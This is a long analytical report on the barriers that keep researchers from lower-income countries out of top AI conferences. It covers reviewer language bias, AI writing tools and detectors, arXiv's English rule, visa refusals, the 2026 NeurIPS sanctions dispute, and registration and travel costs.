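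Even severe reviewer bias could explain only part of poorer countries' low share of papers at top conferences. ICLR received 7,243 submissions in 2024 and accepted about 2,260, or 31%. India's share of all AI publications is at least 17 times its share of papers at the three main conferences. If lower acceptance rates alone explained that gap, ICLR would be accepting fewer than 2% of Indian submissions, which seems very unlikely. Most of the missing papers were probably never submitted, perhaps in some cases because their authors expected unfair reviews.

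### What studies of other computing conferences add

*Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) looks for country-level "publication bias" at seven conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US-based professional society. One of them, KDD, covers data mining, which is close to AI. The researchers calculated how often each author published between 2010 and 2024, then measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone publishes equally and approaches 1 when one person publishes everything. Authors from five countries with high research spending, including the United States and China, contributed significantly more to the inequality than authors from five other countries.

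The data contain only published papers, so they do not show that reviewers favour anyone. A prolific author may have submitted more, written better papers or had an easier time in review. Chelikavada and Bennett mostly blame governments that reward publication.

They also identified authors by first and last name alone, reasoning that each conference has a small community. At a conference as large as KDD, that could count several people named Wei Zhang as one very productive author. Shared names are common in China and South Korea, two of the five high-spending countries, so part of the inequality may come from the method.

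The choice of reviewers is another possible source of bias. In *How international are international computing conferences?*, Garcia Lopez, López Alet and colleagues (2026) studied 13 conferences on computer systems, such as networks and cloud computing. They subtracted each continent's share of accepted papers from its share of places on programme committees, the groups of researchers who review submissions and help decide what to accept.

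| Conference, 2020–2024 | Asia's gap (percentage points) | North America's gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | −38.0 | +31.9 |
| ICDCS | −21.2 | +14.8 |
| SIGCOMM | −14.0 | +12.4 |
| OSDI | −11.8 | +21.8 |
| Middleware | −2.2 | −5.9 |

Asia was under-represented on nearly all the committees. This matters for who has influence over the field, but its effect on acceptance is unclear. At ATC, where the gap was largest, Asia's share of accepted papers rose from about 5% in 2012 to 63% in 2024. ATC's mostly North American committees evidently did not keep Asian papers out, but they may have accepted fewer than more balanced committees would have.

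A delay could explain part of the gap. Organisers tend to recruit established researchers, so a committee may reflect who was publishing five or ten years earlier. Garcia Lopez and colleagues have no data on rejected papers, and their three regions are North America, Europe and Asia, so their results don't cover Africa or separate countries within Asia, such as Japan and Bangladesh. For AI, it would be useful to compare each country's submissions, acceptances and reviewers at NeurIPS or ICLR.

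### Whether AI writing tools increase output

AI writing tools should make it easier to work in English, and authors who need that help have adopted them quickly. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) analyses more than two million biomedical papers and finds that AI-assisted writing grew by about 400% in non-English-speaking countries after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 183% in English-speaking ones. A modest rise in output narrowed the gap between the two groups.

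Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found larger gains. They trained a detector on older abstracts and versions of them rewritten by GPT-3.5, then applied it to 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. They treated an author as having adopted AI from the date of their first paper with signs of AI help. After that date, authors on arXiv with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% more papers than similar authors who had not adopted AI. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gain was 23.7%.

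If everyone in both groups adopted the tools and gained this much, the first group's output would rise by about 16% relative to the second's (1.430 / 1.237). That would roughly cancel the 13% loss calculated earlier, but the match is partly luck because that calculation used invented shares of working time.

Three caveats apply. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that the tools caused the increase, since people may start using them when they have many papers to write. They excluded the core AI subfields to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at institutions in English-speaking countries had gains statistically indistinguishable from those of authors in Asia, so some of the extra papers count for the United States or Britain.

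*Large Language Models in Academia* (Kwon and Yang, 2025), by contrast, found that output rose more for native English speakers than for non-native speakers after large language models became available, and that the gap between the two groups widened. The study covered 4,582 computer scientists at leading American universities, whose output rose by about 8% overall.

The two results may be compatible. Kusumegi and colleagues compare users with non-users, while Kwon and Yang compare language groups whether or not their members used the tools. Non-native speakers at top American universities also already write English well, so they have less to gain from the tools than a lecturer in Dhaka. The subject could also matter, because AI was growing much faster than the rest of computer science and the two language groups may not be equally likely to work on it. The study of preprints is more relevant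 to country comparisons because it includes people who work outside the United States.

Evidence on African authors is especially thin. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of 109,393 *PLOS ONE* articles, found that manuscripts lengthened most for authors in Africa and Asia, which cut the difference in word count by 39%. Longer papers suggest that writing became easier, but they do not raise a country's paper count.

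All these results describe old tools. Today's models write far better than GPT-3.5, so the gains in output could be much larger now.

### From poor English to suspicion of AI

Improving a paper's English may not earn it more favorable reviews. If reviewers had objected only to mistakes that software can correct, the bias at ICLR should have shrunk after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but Lepp and Smith found only a small change. This is a weak test, because their data end with the 2024 conference, and they cite an estimate that ChatGPT had substantially altered only 17.5% of sentences in computer science preprints by January 2024.

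The interviews suggest another reason. Reviewers said they now treat "ChatGPT style" as a clue to who the authors are, and authors described removing features that might expose them as non-native speakers. Authors who use software to correct their English may now have to hide that they used it.

Kusumegi and colleagues found a related change in the 2024 ICLR reviews. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing got higher scores, but among AI-assisted papers they got lower ones. This could be because the elaborate prose in AI-assisted papers often accompanies weak research, or because reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI. Kusumegi and colleagues favour the first explanation. They also warn that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may pay more attention to the author's reputation or institution, which would hurt unknown universities wherever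 reviewers can see names.

Software that detects AI writing can also be wrong in different ways for different countries. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, sampled up to 2,000 journal papers from 2020 in each of 234 combinations of country group and field. They had a language model rewrite the abstracts and recorded which words became more common. "Notably", for example, was about 60 times more likely to appear in the rewritten text. They then estimated the share of AI-modified text, *α*, by treating each sentence in later papers as a mixture:

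*L*(*α*) = (1 − *α*) × *L*ₕ + *α* × *L*ₐ

*L*ₕ is the probability of the sentence's words in human writing, and *L*ₐ is their probability in rewritten text. The best estimate of *α* is the value that makes the whole collection of sentences most likely.

This method, with a single standard for all countries, found about 9% AI-like text in American papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and at most about 1% in Russian ones. Using a separate standard for each country and field removed most of these differences. In papers from 2025, the single standard overestimated AI use most in the United States, Britain and other English-dominant countries, and overestimated it somewhat less in China. It underestimated AI use in Russia, Brazil and Japan.

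By this measure, a journal that applied one standard to every paper would wrongly suspect Americans more often than Brazilians. Wu and Yao argue that the consequences could still be worse for researchers elsewhere, because readers may see polished prose as fluency when the author is American and as a reason for doubt when the author is Chinese. They did not test this, but it fits what reviewers told Lepp and Smith.

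Their result also casts some doubt on the productivity estimates. Kusumegi and colleagues used one standard for each preprint server. If their detector wrongly marked more native English speakers as users, it would have lowered the measured gain for that group and exaggerated the advantage of authors in Asia.

The tools have probably reduced the work of writing in English, but part of the penalty in review now comes from reviewers' suspicion rather than from language mistakes. The evidence for this shift is weaker because it comes largely from 14 interviews and from reviews that end in 2024.

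AI reviewers could reduce language bias by checking methods instead of style, or they could reproduce human reviewers' preferences on a larger scale. Before using an AI reviewer, a conference can test it with little effort by submitting the same paper in several versions of English, with different institutions on the title page, and seeing whether the scores change.

### arXiv's English rule

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required every paper to be in English or to come with a full English translation (Feder, 2026, *Physics Today*). Previously, an English abstract was enough. arXiv's administrators argued that volunteer moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read, that English versions reach more people, and that adequate translation software is free. Opponents, many of them French mathematicians, objected that the rule treats other languages as second-class. The chair of arXiv's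 editorial council expects to revisit the rule within a couple of years.

arXiv accepts machine translations, but authors must check them. It can suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments, according to CERN Courier (2026). SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists, has a stricter rule. Since December 2025 it has refused non-English submissions, even those with an English abstract, as its help page *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* explains.

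The direct effect of arXiv's rule on country counts should be small. Feder reports that only about 1% of arXiv submissions were not in English. If the same were true of the roughly 62,500 preprint items in Stanford HAI's 2024 count, the rule could exclude about 625 of them, or 0.24% of all AI publications counted. Many of their authors will presumably translate them. The 1% leaves out researchers who were already discouraged from using arXiv by the need for English, but databases cannot count papers these researchers never posted.

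Growth in submissions is a bigger problem when comparing years. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which attributes part of the increase to AI tools. A country's preprint count could therefore double without its people doing any more research. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a new limit, now two new submissions per author each month, which will restrict the most prolific authors and may create a break in the data. Analysts who use arXiv should show preprints separately from reviewed papers and mark that date on the chart.

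## Visa refusals, sanctions and the choice of host country

Authors usually have to present a paper that a conference has accepted, often in a country they need a visa to enter. If they are refused a visa, the conference's attendance rules are the first factor in whether the paper still counts towards their country's output.

### When no author can attend

The table compares the rules of six leading conferences. Four appeared in earlier sections, and the other two are AAAI, which covers all of AI, and ACL, the main conference on language processing. The rules for 2026 come from the handbook of NeurIPS (2026), a registration notice from ICML (2026), the author guides of ICLR and CVPR, the registration page of AAAI (2025), and the proceedings of ACL (2026). Where these sources leave gaps, the table uses the 2024 author policy of AAAI and the 2025 registration page of CVPR.

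| Conference | What authors must do | If none of them can travel |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Buy an in-person registration and present at an official site | A stand-in may present in serious circumstances, but organisers may revoke acceptance if nobody does |
| ICML | Buy one registration, which can be virtual | The paper stays |
| ICLR | Buy one in-person registration | No virtual posters, and no stated penalty |
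| CVPR | Register and present at the conference | No stated penalty; in 2025 authors could attend online at the in-person price |
| AAAI | Register at the in-person rate and present in person | In 2024, organisers removed the paper unless they had approved an exception |
| ACL | Register the paper for presentation | Authors can take part remotely |

A visa refusal cannot keep a paper out of ICML, provided that one author pays for a virtual registration, and it is unlikely to keep one out of ACL. NeurIPS organisers reserve the right to revoke acceptance but may choose not to, and the handbook gives no figures for how often they have revoked it. Authors can also ask a colleague who can enter the host country more easily to present for them.

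The ICLR and CVPR guides don't guarantee that an unpresented paper will stay in the proceedings. But CVPR papers go online two weeks before the conference, so to remove one, the organisers would have to withdraw a paper that was already public and might already be in a database.

AAAI's 2024 policy is the strictest of the six. Authors had to report exceptional circumstances by 30 December 2023, more than seven weeks before the conference opened, although the organisers also promised to consider last-minute problems. The policy doesn't mention visas, so authors deciding where to submit could not be sure that a refusal would qualify, though it presumably would.

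Analysts who count a wider set of conferences will find harsher rules. IEEE EMBC's *Author Non-Attendance Policy Summary* (2026) covers a biomedical engineering conference in Toronto that offered no remote option. If a visa refusal left a paper without a presenter, the organisers would most likely not publish it, even if the authors documented the refusal. Documenting it did keep the authors off a no-show list, which lasts at least two years and lets organisers reject a person's later submissions. 3DV, a computer vision conference, also removes papers that nobody presents in person, but after a visa refusal it keeps the paper if the authors still pay for registration.

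Other organisers are more flexible. The *Attendance policy* of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, may allow an online talk if the authors tried to get a visa in good time and could not find anyone to present in their place. MSR's *Virtual attendance* describes a similar exception at ICSE, the main software engineering conference, for people who could not get a Brazilian visa in 2026. A country could therefore lose a paper to a visa refusal in biomedical engineering but not in machine learning.

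Where organisers do remove papers, teams that work entirely in one country are the most exposed. If a Kenyan group has an American co-author, the American can present in San Diego. In the invented three-paper example from the section on assigning papers to countries, only paper C has all its authors in Kenya. If the organisers remove it because neither author got a visa, Kenya's share falls from 60% to 50% under full counting, from 43% to 15% under fractional counting, and from 33% to nothing under first-author counting. A comparison that uses fractional counting is much more sensitive to visa refusals than one that uses full counting.

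Even so, the removal of accepted papers can explain little of the gap between lower-middle-income countries' share of papers at the top conferences and their share of all AI publications. These countries had the equivalent of 114 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025, or 1.1% of the total. If visa problems had removed half of their accepted papers, which is far more than the rules make likely, restoring them would raise the share to about 2.2%, while India alone has 12.4% of all AI publications with a known country. If visas greatly affect the count, they must do so mainly before papers are submitted.

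### Documented refusals and delays

The best-known cases come from Canada. Shortly before NeurIPS opened in Montreal in 2018, The Logic's *Researchers still waiting on visas* reported that academics at institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oxford were still waiting for visa decisions, some of them months after applying. One person complained that Canada was taking over two months to issue visas to doctoral students due to present their work.

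In 2019 NeurIPS met in Vancouver. Canada refused visas to about 30 members of Black in AI, an organisation that supports Black researchers in the field, but later admitted about half of them.

Some 15 people is a small number for a conference with thousands of participants, but it matters for countries with few papers there. In 2018, all lower-middle-income countries together had the equivalent of only 12 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If each of the 15 had lost a paper from one of these countries, the loss would have exceeded the countries' combined total from the year before.

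Black in AI holds its own workshop alongside NeurIPS, and many of the members who sought visas were probably travelling for that. A count of main-conference papers would have left out the workshop papers whether or not their authors were allowed into the host country.

Workshop authors still have the most difficulty with timing, because workshops usually choose their papers late. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* warns that authors who wait for acceptance before applying will very likely not have a visa decision by the time of the conference. It recommends buying a registration and applying as early as possible. A student submitting a first paper to a workshop must therefore spend money on the trip before knowing whether the paper will be accepted.

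A refused visa can lower the research count of a country other than the applicant's own, because governments decide on visas partly by nationality, while bibliometric counts go by affiliation. If a refusal keeps an Indian doctoral student at MIT from publishing a paper, the count for the United States falls. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, has never attended NeurIPS and told The Transmitter that the difficulty of getting US visas is part of the reason. If that difficulty has also kept any of Roudi's papers out of the conference, it lowered Britain's count, not Iran's. Visa trouble for emigrants working in rich countries can therefore narrow the measured gap between rich and poor countries.

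Conference organisers seldom publish the number of visa refusals, although they hold much of the information. NeurIPS asks people who need a US visa to enter their passport country and visa application number on its website. ICLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises a refund to anyone who can document that they applied for a visa by a set date and were refused or got no answer. Organisers could use such records to report how many people from each country requested an invitation letter, how many later reported a refusal, and how many of those had an accepted paper. The totals would be incomplete, since some people never report a refusal, but much better evidence than a few news stories.

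Official statistics are only a partial substitute for data on researchers. The US State Department publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality every year. These rates mix researchers with tourists and business travellers, and someone with a university post and an invitation to speak may do better than the average applicant. The rates also exclude people who gave up before applying. An analyst can use them to identify the nationalities for which visas are a serious obstacle, but shouldn't estimate lost research by multiplying a country's accepted papers by its refusal rate.

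A visa delay can keep someone from attending a conference just as a refusal can. ACL's *Conference Venue* page for San Diego in 2026 put the time to get a US visa at one to four months and noted that applicants normally need an interview at an embassy or consulate. NeurIPS advises people to apply for an Australian visa at least six to eight weeks before they travel, and describes the wait for a US interview as highly variable.

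US policy makes the usual refusal rates and waiting times irrelevant for some nationalities. A presidential proclamation of June 2025 barred most nationals of 12 countries, seven of them in Africa, from entering the United States, and restricted entry for nationals of seven more. Another, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lengthened the list and suspended new visitor visas for Nigerians, among others. Both proclamations have exceptions. Because such lists change, an analyst should check which restrictions applied at the submission deadline as well as on the date of the conference.

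### Papers never submitted and contacts never made

Attendance rules can affect authors long before any visa refusal. Authors who submit to CVPR agree that one of them will present the paper at the conference. WSDM expects authors to have an idea of who will attend and how they will pay for it. A lecturer in Lagos who can't expect to reach the host country has good reason to choose a journal instead. If the database includes the journal paper, Nigeria's total count need not fall, but its count at top venues will.

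The evidence that visa problems keep papers out of conferences is mostly personal testimony, such as Roudi's. It is credible, but it doesn't show how many papers are missing. A better test would be to compare the number of ICLR submissions, which are public, from each country in years when the conference met in places with different visa rules. If Nigerian submissions rose whenever entry was easy for Nigerians, and those from countries with similar research did not, visas would be a plausible explanation.

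Missing a conference can also reduce later output, because researchers meet future co-authors there, hear about jobs and learn which problems others consider important. Someone who misses several may write fewer papers, or choose topics that reviewers find less interesting. This effect could be larger than the loss of accepted papers, because it continues for years.

The effect of attending a conference on a researcher's later work is much harder to measure. Comparing people who attended with people who stayed at home would mislead, because those who attend tend to have more money and better-known supervisors. It would be fairer to compare applicants who were admitted to the host country with similar applicants who were refused. In the 2019 Black in AI group, roughly half were admitted and half refused, and someone could look up how many papers and new co-authors each half had five years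 later. With only about 15 people in each half, though, one unusually productive person could decide the result.

Attending a conference can raise or lower a country's later paper count. If a Ghanaian student meets an employer at NeurIPS and moves to London, Ghana's count may fall. If the student instead meets a co-author and stays in Accra, it may rise. A visa refusal harms the student in both cases, but it lowers Ghana's future count only if the student would have stayed.

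### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

A dispute in March 2026 concerned a rule that would have kept papers out of NeurIPS regardless of whether their authors could travel.

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation published its handbook for the 2026 conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The Foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook identified these organisations by linking to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.

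On 25 March the China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS, asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide other academic services to it. On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for the conference that year, despite having no affiliation with any listed institution.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology joined the criticism, accusing the NeurIPS organisers of politicising academic affairs (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). According to the journalist Eduardo Baptista, the association also stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and planned to spend the money on domestic conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. Soon afterwards, on the same day, NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the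 rule.

Accounts differ on which organisations the original rule covered. Caixin's article, written the day before the reversal, describes a ban on organisations on one US sanctions list. An AI-generated summary attached to the article says this is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), people and organisations with whom Americans generally may not do business, and that it includes Huawei and SenseTime. The summary is not a reliable source for who is an SDN, and it doesn't explain what NeurIPS changed.

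According to NeurIPS (2026), the OFAC tool linked from the handbook covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. The Foundation blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. So the handbook had excluded more organisations than just the Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), and the correction limited the ban to SDNs and those connected with them.

NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page now sets out the narrower rule. The conference can't accept papers from an SDN, or from anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with one. It will consider papers from organisations that the US government lists as "Non-SDN", a label for those under lesser restrictions. (The page places OFAC in the State Department, which may confuse readers who go looking for the list.)

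A sanctions rule affects a country count far more directly than a visa refusal does. An author without a visa can still submit a paper, pass review and, at most of the six conferences, keep the paper in the proceedings with the help of a co-author, a stand-in or a video link. Under the sanctions rule, the conference can't review the paper at all. The rule also applies to institutions, which analysts use to assign papers to countries, so every paper it excludes is missing from the count for the country whose organisations the United States has listed.

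Partner countries could lose credit too. If a listed company in China and a university in Australia write a paper together, the conference must refuse the whole paper, and under full counting each country's total falls by one.

If the broader rule had stayed, it would mainly have reduced China's count, with little effect on Ghana's or Bolivia's. The narrower rule still excludes some research, but it would hardly change a comparison of most low- and middle-income countries.

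Sanctions have threatened academic publishing before. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get US government permission before editing papers from countries under trade embargoes. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to keep reviewing and editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter. Roudi suggested that NeurIPS at least tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions.

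The broad rule lasted four days, but the boycott may have continued after it ended. ICLR is a useful comparison because submissions to its 2026 conference closed in September 2025, six months before the dispute. If China's share falls at NeurIPS 2026 but rises at ICLR and ICML in 2026 and 2027, the boycott is a likely cause. If the share falls at all three conferences, analysts should look for another explanation.

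### Moving the conference

Many researchers propose holding conferences in countries that are easier to enter. ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. The figures below come from the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Learning Representations*, which gives attendance only up to 2024.

| Year and place | Participants | Countries | Submissions | Accepted papers |
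|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, online | 5,200 | 81 | 3,422 | 1,095 |
| 2023, Kigali | 3,758 | 73 | 4,955 | 1,575 |
| 2024, Vienna | 6,533 | 79 | 7,304 | 2,260 |
| 2025, Singapore | Not given | Not given | 11,672 | 3,704 |
| 2026, Rio de Janeiro | Not given | Not given | 18,949 | 5,339 |

Fewer people took part in the Kigali conference than in those before and after it, and they came from fewer countries. Kigali may still have widened access, because the number of countries would stay the same if Rwanda went from 2 participants to 200. Judging this requires the number of participants working in each African country, which the article doesn't give.

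The host city does not seem to have put authors off submitting. Submissions rose by 45% for Kigali, 47% for Vienna, 60% for Singapore and 62% for Rio.

It is harder to tell whether holding ICLR 2023 in Kigali changed who published. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues provide counts by income group, but their ICLR figures for 2023 are too inflated to use.

Later years show no obvious gain. At ICLR 2026, three years after Kigali, the shares of low-income and lower-middle-income countries were no higher than at the three main conferences in 2025. The Rio venue may have helped Brazilian authors, but Brazil is in the same income group as China, whose papers would hide any increase in the group's share. One week was unlikely to change much, because a student who became interested in research in Kigali still needed a supervisor, a computer and several years to produce a paper.

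Changing the host country also changes the visa rules, so moving a conference to Brazil makes it easier for some nationalities to attend and harder for others. ICLR (2026) had to arrange letters from a local business for participants whose Brazilian visa applications required one. ICSE, which met in the same city that month, had to use its online exception for people who could not get a visa. Before choosing a city, organisers could list the passports their recent authors hold and check how many of those authors would need a visa for each candidate country and how often that country refuses such applications.

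NeurIPS has tried holding its conference at several sites at once. In 2025 it added a second location in Mexico City and announced an affiliated meeting in Europe (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 conference has its main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris. A researcher from a country under US entry restrictions can ask to present in Paris.

NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place for each accepted paper, but not at the site the authors prefer. If a site fills up, the organisers allocate places partly at random, taking need and preference into account. Authors can't then change the site or the presenter. If the organisers assign a presenter to Atlanta and the United States then refuses a visa, the presenter can't move to Paris, even if places remain there. The handbook's provision for a stand-in may save the paper, but the original presenter still misses the conference.

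The timetable makes this worse. Authors had until 30 September to state their preferences, ten weeks before Atlanta opens on 9 December. ACL estimates that a US visa can take up to four months. Authors could register with the general public and request an invitation letter from 3 September, but that was still only about three months ahead, and they had to guess which site they would get. Reserving some of the Paris and Sydney places for people who can't enter the United States would fix much of the problem with few drawbacks.

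Holding a conference at several sites does not exempt it from sanctions. NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney, Australia, but US sanctions law still applies because the foundation that runs the conference is under US jurisdiction. Some researchers have suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. That would be a much larger step than holding the conference abroad, and the new host country might have sanctions of its own.

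Issuing invitation letters earlier is a cheaper remedy for visa delays. At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, authors must register before they can get a letter. ACL let prospective authors request letters for its 2026 conference before formally committing their papers. This gives them more time to get a visa, though they risk losing the visa fee if reviewers reject the paper. An early letter helps when visa decisions are slow, but not when a government refuses most applicants of a given nationality or bars them altogether.

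ICML's rule is the most effective remedy for the paper count alone, because it separates publication from travel. Authors know before they submit that a visa refusal can't block publication, so they have less reason not to submit. Those who are refused a visa still miss the informal conversations at the conference, which virtual registration hardly replaces. To preserve those as well, organisers need to choose host countries that most authors can enter.

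## Conference registration and travel costs

Authors who can enter the host country still have to pay a fee to keep their paper in the proceedings, as well as the cost of travelling to the conference. A paper may still be counted if its authors can't afford the trip, but it won't be if they can't pay the fee.

### What authors pay to keep a paper in the proceedings

EACL, the European sister conference of ACL, charged students who registered early for 2026 $325 to attend in person, plus $200 to register a paper (*Registration Information*). The online charges were $150 and $100. One registration covers up to two papers, and the organisers remove any paper that no author has registered by the deadline.

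Conferences differ in whether a student's registration is enough to cover a paper. ICLR, NeurIPS (*Author Registration*), ICML (*Author Registration*) and AISTATS (*Author Registration*), a smaller machine learning conference, all accept one. ECML-PKDD (2026), a European machine learning conference, does not accept one if the student is the only author registering. IEEE ISCAS, a conference on circuits and systems, publishes a paper only if the presenting author pays a full, non-student fee and presents in person (*Registration*).

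The table gives early prices for 2026, with those for ECML-PKDD taken from ECML-PKDD's *Registration*.

| Conference | Student, attending only | Student with a paper | Other academic with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EACL | $325 | $525 | $850 |
| IEEE ISCAS, non-members | $550 | $960 | $960 |
| ECML-PKDD | €550 | €750 | €750 |

EACL participants also need an ACL membership for the year, at $50 for students and $100 for everyone else.

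ICLR's 2026 prices are harder to compare because the conference quotes them through an online form that asks for an affiliation and a choice of sessions. ICLR's *Registration Levels* lists fixed prices for 2023, when the conference met in Kigali. Early in-person registration cost students $500 and others $750, and online registration cost students $75 and others $150.

Authors cannot always save on registration fees by presenting online. At SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue systems, authors with permission to present online pay the in-person rate. AAAI's 2026 meeting offered students online attendance for $40, according to a workshop's *Payment and Visa Information* page, but presenting authors could not use that rate.

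Some registration rules favour large laboratories. At ICML, a professor with ten accepted papers can cover them all with one registration, so the fee per paper is a tenth of what a group with a single paper pays. KDD removes this advantage by requiring a different registered person for every paper, but a lecturer who has written two papers alone then needs someone else to register for the second. KDD also charges student presenters the full author rate.

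Payment methods can also be an obstacle. ICLR takes only credit cards and does not issue invoices. It warns that some institutional cards have failed because they work only with certain merchants or need advance notice of large payments. If a university pays only by invoice, the author has to use a personal card and claim the money back.

Few conferences set lower prices by country. One that did was the 2026 meeting of the International Biometric Society, a society of statisticians, held in Seoul, where ICML also met that year. The society listed an early rate of $600 for ordinary members and $240 for ordinary members from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Students from LMICs got a much smaller reduction, from $200 to $155. *Register for IBC 2026* lists a standard rate of $355 for ordinary LMIC members, so a late grant decision could cost a member $115.

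### The same trip for a Nigerian and an American student

Suppose a doctoral student in Nigeria and one in the United States each present a paper abroad at a conference with EACL's prices. The registration and membership fees below are real. The flight, hotel and visa costs are illustrative round figures, since actual costs depend on the host city and date.

| Cost | Student in Nigeria | Student in the US |
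|---|---|---|
| Early registration with a paper | $525 | $525 |
| ACL membership | $50 | $50 |
| Return flight (assumed) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Six hotel nights at $100 (assumed) | $600 | $600 |
| Visa (assumed) | $100 | $0 |
| Total | $2,275 | $2,175 |
| Paid by the student | $2,275 | $0, if a grant covers it |

The totals are nearly the same, but incomes differ. Nigeria is a lower-middle-income country, so its GNI per person is at most $4,635 a year, and the trip would cost at least 49% of that. If the three assumed costs were halved, the total would be $1,425, still at least 31% of GNI per person. GNI per person is not a salary, and a lecturer may earn more than the average and a student less, but the comparison shows why few people could pay for such a trip themselves.

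The American student may also have to pay first and wait to be reimbursed from the grant, which is an inconvenience for someone with a credit card and a regular stipend. The Nigerian student won't be reimbursed unless a university, employer or conference offers to do so.

The same student could publish for far less by registering online. Online student registration at EACL with a paper costs $250, or $300 with membership, about 13% of the cost of the trip. If all the authors live in regions that qualify for free or sliding-scale online registration, they can register the paper at that rate. A co-author living in Germany would disqualify the team from the reduced rate but might well have a grant to pay the ordinary rate.

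Some papers can be published with no registration or travel costs. ACL (2026) required no registration for papers in Findings, a companion volume for work not accepted into the main programme, if their authors chose not to present. But EACL required Findings papers to be presented in person or online.

At the other extreme, a Nigerian student who is the presenting author at IEEE ISCAS must pay the $960 fee and travel to the conference, at an assumed cost of $1,700, for a total of $2,660. The minimum cost of publishing a paper therefore ranges from nothing to more than half of Nigeria's GNI per person, depending on the venue.

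Registration fees alone probably cause few accepted papers to be removed from ICML or ACL, because authors can publish there without travelling and a co-author or department can often cover a few hundred dollars. Travel costs are more likely to matter at conferences that require someone to present in person. Like visa problems, they are also more likely to matter earlier, by discouraging authors from submitting. Organisers could replace this guess with evidence by publishing how many accepted papers from each country they removed because nobody registered.

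### What financial aid covers

ICLR (2026) supported 250 researchers at its 2025 conference, or about one for every 15 of the 3,704 accepted papers, although workshop authors and reviewers can receive awards too. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries together had the equivalent of fewer than 120 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025. Even allowing for joint papers, which this figure counts only in part, ICLR could probably have offered some support to one author of every paper it accepted from those countries. But ICLR also gives priority to students and to under-represented groups from anywhere, and it does not report how many awards went to each country.

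The form of an award matters as much as the number of awards. In 2026, successful applicants could ask ICLR to prepay their registration, up to six hotel nights, or both, but ICLR had at most 40 hotel rooms to offer. Otherwise, they could claim back between $400 and $1,500 in expenses, including flights and visa fees. ICLR paid these claims up to eight weeks after the conference and could deduct up to $40 in bank charges.

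Even with the maximum repayment, the Nigerian student in the example would lose at least $775, and would have to pay the full $2,275 upfront. If the student bought a flight and the visa application then failed, ICLR would refund the registration fee but not the flight, because only people who attend in person can claim travel expenses.

ICML (2026) offers registration and seven hotel nights, which avoids most of the delay, but it cannot pay for travel. The student in the example would still need $1,100 for the flight and visa. ICML's volunteers work two shifts of about four hours each and have their registration refunded afterwards, but they don't get a hotel room.

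Deadlines can force authors to commit before they know whether they will get a subsidy. EACL planned to announce its subsidies on 16 February 2026, one day before the paper registration deadline. At ACL, authors had to register papers by 11 May, but subsidy decisions were due by 26 May. Applicants could register with payment pending, but they owed the full amount if ACL turned them down.

ACL's rules on online subsidies are also confusing. According to its registration page, teams based wholly in eligible regions can register papers at the reduced rate, but the *Call for Virtual Registration Subsidies* limits subsidies to people who are not registering a paper. These may be separate schemes, but an author who reads only the call could easily conclude that they can't publish at the reduced rate.

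Companies also offer some aid. Citadel, an American investment firm, advertises a travel grant for ICLR 2026 in *Conference*. Applicants agree that Citadel may include them in future recruiting. The terms mention Citadel's travel agency, so winners may not have to pay for flights in advance.

### What happened when conferences went online

In 2020 and 2021 most conferences moved online. Participants no longer needed flights, hotels or visas, and some organisers waived registration fees. If these costs had kept researchers in poorer countries away, more of them should have attended.

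Moving conferences online brought in more people from poorer countries, at least in some fields. The best comparison comes from astronomy. *How to organize an online conference* (2021) maps the participants of a meeting in Boston and of its online successor. North American attendance stayed about the same, and European attendance quadrupled. Attendance from South America, Africa and Asia, particularly India, was much higher online, although the totals remained fairly small. Travel evidently keeps people from rich countries away too, so going online can greatly increase African attendance without raising Africa's share by much.

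A quantum science meeting had a similar result. *Q-Turn* (2022) reports that its 2018 edition in Brazil drew many people from the Americas but lacked participants from Africa, Asia and Oceania, while the 2020 online edition had a more varied audience. The organisers had also made geographic diversity a goal in 2020, so the online format may not fully explain the change.

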